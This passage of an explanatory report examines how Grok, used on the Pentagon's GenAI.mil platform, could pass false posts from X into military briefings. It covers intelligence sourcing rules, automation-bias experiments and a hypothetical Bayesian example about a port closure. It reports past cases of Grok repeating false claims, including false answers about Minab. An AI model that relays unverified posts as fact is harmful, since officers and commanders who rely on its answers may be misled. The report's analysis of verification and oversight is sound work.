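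A system that reads every public post, rather than a small sample, is also less likely to miss the only witness in a remote place, and it can find the denial when it appears. The Air Force thought this was worth paying almost four times the lowest bid, although that does not prove the alerts were accurate.

Both advantages depend on showing users the original post and who wrote it, and neither requires a chatbot to decide whether the post is true. Grok's connection to X would be justified only if it helped staff interpret posts better than they could with Dataminr's alerts and a phone. The Pentagon could test this by giving the same mix of true and false reports to two groups of analysts, one with alerts alone and one with alerts and Grok, and comparing their speed and errors.

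Early posts are most useful for precautions that take little time or effort and are easy to reverse. A guard at a base near Almera who receives the false report at 9:01 can close the gate and reopen it after the denial at 9:30, but a captain who turns a supply ship toward another port at 9:01 may lose an hour before the ship is back on course.

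## From a false post to a command decision

Suppose Grok tells the officer at ten past nine that an explosion has closed Almera. The critics' third claim is that the officer will put this into a briefing without catching the error, and the fourth is that a commander will then act on it. Whether the officer catches the error depends partly on their job. Intelligence analysts must follow detailed rules on sources and probability, but most of the three million people who can use GenAI.mil have other jobs.

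### Rules for intelligence analysts

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets common rules for their written analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including the age of the information, the source's motive and "possible denial and deception". They must separate what a source reported from what they assume or conclude, and consider other explanations. They must also express probabilities in fixed terms, such as "likely" for 55–80%.

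Under these rules, an analyst reporting the claim that an explosion had closed Almera would have to describe the account that posted it, estimate how likely it was to be true, and mention alternatives, such as a hoax or a blast somewhere else.

ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, lists tweets among possible sources. Analysts must cite "the most original source" that is suitable, so the endnote about Almera should lead to the first post, not to a copy or Grok's answer. The directive also strongly encourages them to summarize their sources' strengths and weaknesses, including which sources really corroborate one another. If a source might change or disappear, as a post can, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year.

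In December 2024 ODNI updated a more detailed standard for public and commercial information. It covers how to cite AI-generated material and calls on agencies to limit the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data, according to Federal News Network. According to a guide by Pangea Research, analysts must describe an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge what it contributed. When a provider passes on someone else's data, analysts must also identify the original source and any changes. Both rules would apply to a report that used Grok's summary of posts.

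However, the sourcing directive covers only the types of report that each agency designates and that go to readers outside the agency. In a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, an agency may issue a report first and add the full sourcing up to 30 days later. That is reasonable when lives depend on speed, but early posts from X are also most tempting in these situations. A commander could act on the report about Almera weeks before the endnotes arrived.

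### Instructions for other GenAI.mil users

Both directives apply to the intelligence community, a group of agencies that includes the National Security Agency and other parts of the Pentagon. Army intelligence staff must also follow *Army Directive 2025-15 (Use of Publicly Available Information for Intelligence Activities)* (2025). Under that directive, looking at public information is research, but copying, saving or using it is collection, which is subject to further rules. An Army intelligence officer who pasted Grok's answer into a report would probably be collecting information.

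None of these rules would normally cover a logistics officer who pasted the same answer into a supply plan, because supply planning is not intelligence work. Yet the Pentagon encourages such staff to look things up themselves. Hegseth approved GenAI.mil for research as well as for writing documents in the memo announcing it, according to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025).

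The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), issued in January 2026, states that Marines must critically evaluate and verify any output from GenAI.mil before using it for official purposes, and that they are accountable for whatever they produce with it. An earlier Marine policy, quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), said more bluntly that users should "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use".

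These instructions apply to logistics officers as well as analysts, so ordinary users also have a duty to check. But the January message does not explain how to verify an answer. An officer might open Grok's links, find that the posts exist and consider the answer verified. ODNI's rules are more useful here because they direct analysts to find the original source and consider whether the other sources add anything.

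Training could fill this gap, but few users seem to have had any by the spring of 2026. The War Department offered free training to all employees when it opened the platform. According to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), sources said a little over a week later that the Pentagon had not released comprehensive guides or formal training, apart from a ban on uploading personal data. In May 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that more than 30,000 of over 1.2 million users had received training (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). That is about one user in 40, although the figure may leave out people who used the self-help material on the site.

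A defense official gave DefenseScoop a warning about Gemini much like the critics' warning about Grok. The official said that Gemini on GenAI.mil drew on saved web pages by default, which could "contaminate or degrade model outputs", and that the average user would not know to look for the setting that turned this off. The official called this "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". That is an exaggeration, because chatbots answer questions about recent news much better with web search than without it. But the official is right about the setting, and if the Pentagon ever adds X Search to Grok for Government, many users will keep whatever default the Pentagon chooses.

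### Five reports or one report copied five times

To verify the Almera story, the officer has to work out how many independent sources it has. Suppose the chance of an explosion there on any given morning is 1%, and a post reporting an explosion is four times as likely to appear when there has been one as when there hasn't. Both numbers are invented, and 1% is far too high for most ports.

The calculation is easiest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1% equals odds of 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, each independent post multiplies the first number by four. Five posts multiply it by 4⁵, or 1,024, so the odds become 1,024 to 99. This equals a probability of 1,024 / (1,024 + 99), or about 91%.

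Now suppose that one person wrote the first post and four others copied it without knowing anything about the port. They would have copied it whether it was true or false, so only the first post changes the odds. The odds are then 4 to 99, a probability of 4/103, or about 4%.

The last column of the table gives the term that an intelligence analyst would have to use for each probability.

| Posts | Odds of an explosion | Probability | Term in Directive 203 |
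|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% | Almost no chance |
| One, with any number of copies | 4 to 99 | 4% | Almost no chance |
| Two independent posts | 16 to 99 | 14% | Very unlikely |
| Three independent posts | 64 to 99 | 39% | Unlikely |
| Four independent posts | 256 to 99 | 72% | Likely |
| Five independent posts | 1,024 to 99 | 91% | Very likely |

A summary can easily hide this difference, because "five accounts on X report an explosion at Almera" is true in both cases. If the officer copies that sentence into a briefing slide without the links, the commander cannot tell which case it is.

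Real posts often fall between the two extremes. A dockworker who reposts the rumor because he also heard a bang adds some evidence, though less than a separate report would. A forger with five accounts can make the problem harder by writing five posts in different words, so that none looks like a copy. If the forger would have published them with or without an explosion, they are no evidence of one, and the probability stays at 1%.

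Counting copies as separate reports also makes the error harder to correct. Suppose the harbor authority is 50 times more likely to deny an explosion if there wasn't one than if there was. After a denial, an officer who had correctly put the probability of an explosion at 4% would lower it to less than 0.1%. An officer who had counted the copies and put it at 91% would lower it only to 17%, and might still want to avoid the port.

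### Experiments on automation bias

Staff who trust the software too much may never look at the posts. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied it in about 9,000 adults from nine countries. The participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten test rounds, with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each picture.

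In most test rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice, and could then keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most easily swayed. After advice from the AI, their estimated chance of changing an answer was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round of the task right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every round wrong. Some of the advice was correct, so a changed answer was not necessarily an error.

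The result raises concerns about GenAI.mil, where more than a million people have started using generative AI since December 2025. Many of them probably now have the moderate experience that made participants most open to the AI's advice. An officer who has never dealt with Almera is also in much the same position as someone who did badly in the practice rounds.

A later experiment is more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, the cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

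Those percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjustment for factors such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference, but they did not test this. The two groups also took the survey three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

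The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates distrust of the AI. About 524 trials should have included AI advice, given 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions. Kahn and colleagues counted 516, so they seem to have included nearly all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer and the cadet had no reason to change it.

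Neither experiment used a language model or tested serving officers or analysts. The cadets' result shows that future officers can resist bad advice when they can check it, as the cadets could by looking at the picture. The officer at ten past nine cannot see Almera and may have no other way to check Grok's answer. Grok would also answer in fluent sentences with links, which might make an error more convincing or easier to trace.

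An assistant that is usually right may be riskier in this respect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate system than with an erratic one. If the same is true of chatbots, Grok's good record on established news could leave staff less alert to the occasional planted report.

Too much distrust can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected the identification. Telling staff to ignore everything from Grok would keep planted posts from misleading them, but they would also miss any true warnings it gave.

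### The XVIII Airborne Corps order

The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that commands several divisions, has already used GenAI.mil for military planning, according to two reports. SecureWorld (2026) reported that the corps used the platform to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in US Southern Command's area, which covers most of Latin America. The work took six weeks instead of the usual six to nine months and needed fewer staff.

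SecureWorld attributes the example to congressional testimony in 2026 but does not name the witness or the hearing. An obvious candidate is a House subcommittee's 14 May hearing, but Stanley's written statement for it uses other examples and does not mention the corps. The transcript in Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing* shows that neither he nor Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the platform, mentioned the example in his opening remarks. It may have come up later that day or at a different hearing.

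The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* gives a similar account, attributed to an unnamed Pentagon official. The official also gave a figure of about six weeks but said such orders normally take nine to 12 months. Both accounts seem to come from the Pentagon, which wants to show that the platform saves time, and neither includes an assessment of the order's quality.

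The example shows that GenAI.mil is used for more than travel forms and market research, but it is not evidence about Grok, because Gemini was the only assistant on the platform at the time and the order was for an exercise. An operations order tells subordinate units what to do, and it normally begins with a description of the situation. If an assistant with live search drafted that description, a false report about a port could become an assumption in every plan based on the order.

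The risk would be much smaller if the assistant only organized what the staff had told it. Three officers described such a case for the Modern War Institute at West Point. During a training exercise, their brigade's staff talked through a plan for 20 minutes while software transcribed the discussion. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order. A rumor from X could have entered that draft only if somebody in the room had repeated it. It is unclear from the reports on the XVIII Airborne Corps whether its staff worked this way.

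Stanley gave Congress another example of GenAI.mil being used close to operations. He wrote that its users had built more than 60,000 AI agents, some of which provide "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict". Applying that law depends on facts, such as whether a building is a school, and Grok's false answers about Minab concerned a fact of this kind.

### The commander's decision

Commanders have sources other than GenAI.mil. For operations, they use the Maven Smart System, which had more than 50,000 users in May 2026. Stanley described it as a shared display for everyone from deployed troops to the president and said his teams had recently added new sources of intercepted communications. A commander could check a briefing about Almera against these sources.

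But AI also leaves less time and fewer people for checking. Stanley wrote that coordinating targets in the Middle East now takes hours instead of weeks. Kahn and colleagues wrote that before 2026 the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, did targeting work with 20 people about as well as a unit in the Iraq war had done with more than 2,000. Much of that saving is surely worthwhile, but a team of 20 has fewer people who might notice that a photograph shows the wrong port.

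Counting copied posts as independent reports could change a commander's decision. Suppose diverting a supply ship wastes one hour if the port of Almera is open, and sailing on wastes ten if it is closed. To lose the least time on average, the commander should divert the ship only if the chance of a closure is above about 9%. With five copies of one post, the chance is 4%, so the ship should sail on. If the copies are counted as independent in the briefing, the chance appears to be 91%, and diverting the ship seems clearly right.

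This example is hypothetical, and so is the final step of the critics' warning. In the documented cases of Grok repeating false claims from X, the questions came from members of the public, journalists or researchers. Neither those cases nor the reported use of a Grok model in the strikes on Iran is evidence that a post has influenced a military decision through Grok.

Such a case would be hard to prove, because some of the evidence could disappear. GenAI.mil keeps chat histories, according to the Marine Corps message, so Grok's answer might survive. But the post's author could delete it, and the rule about keeping a record for a year applies only to intelligence reports. A supply officer and a commander could both act on a false post without learning that the information came from X.
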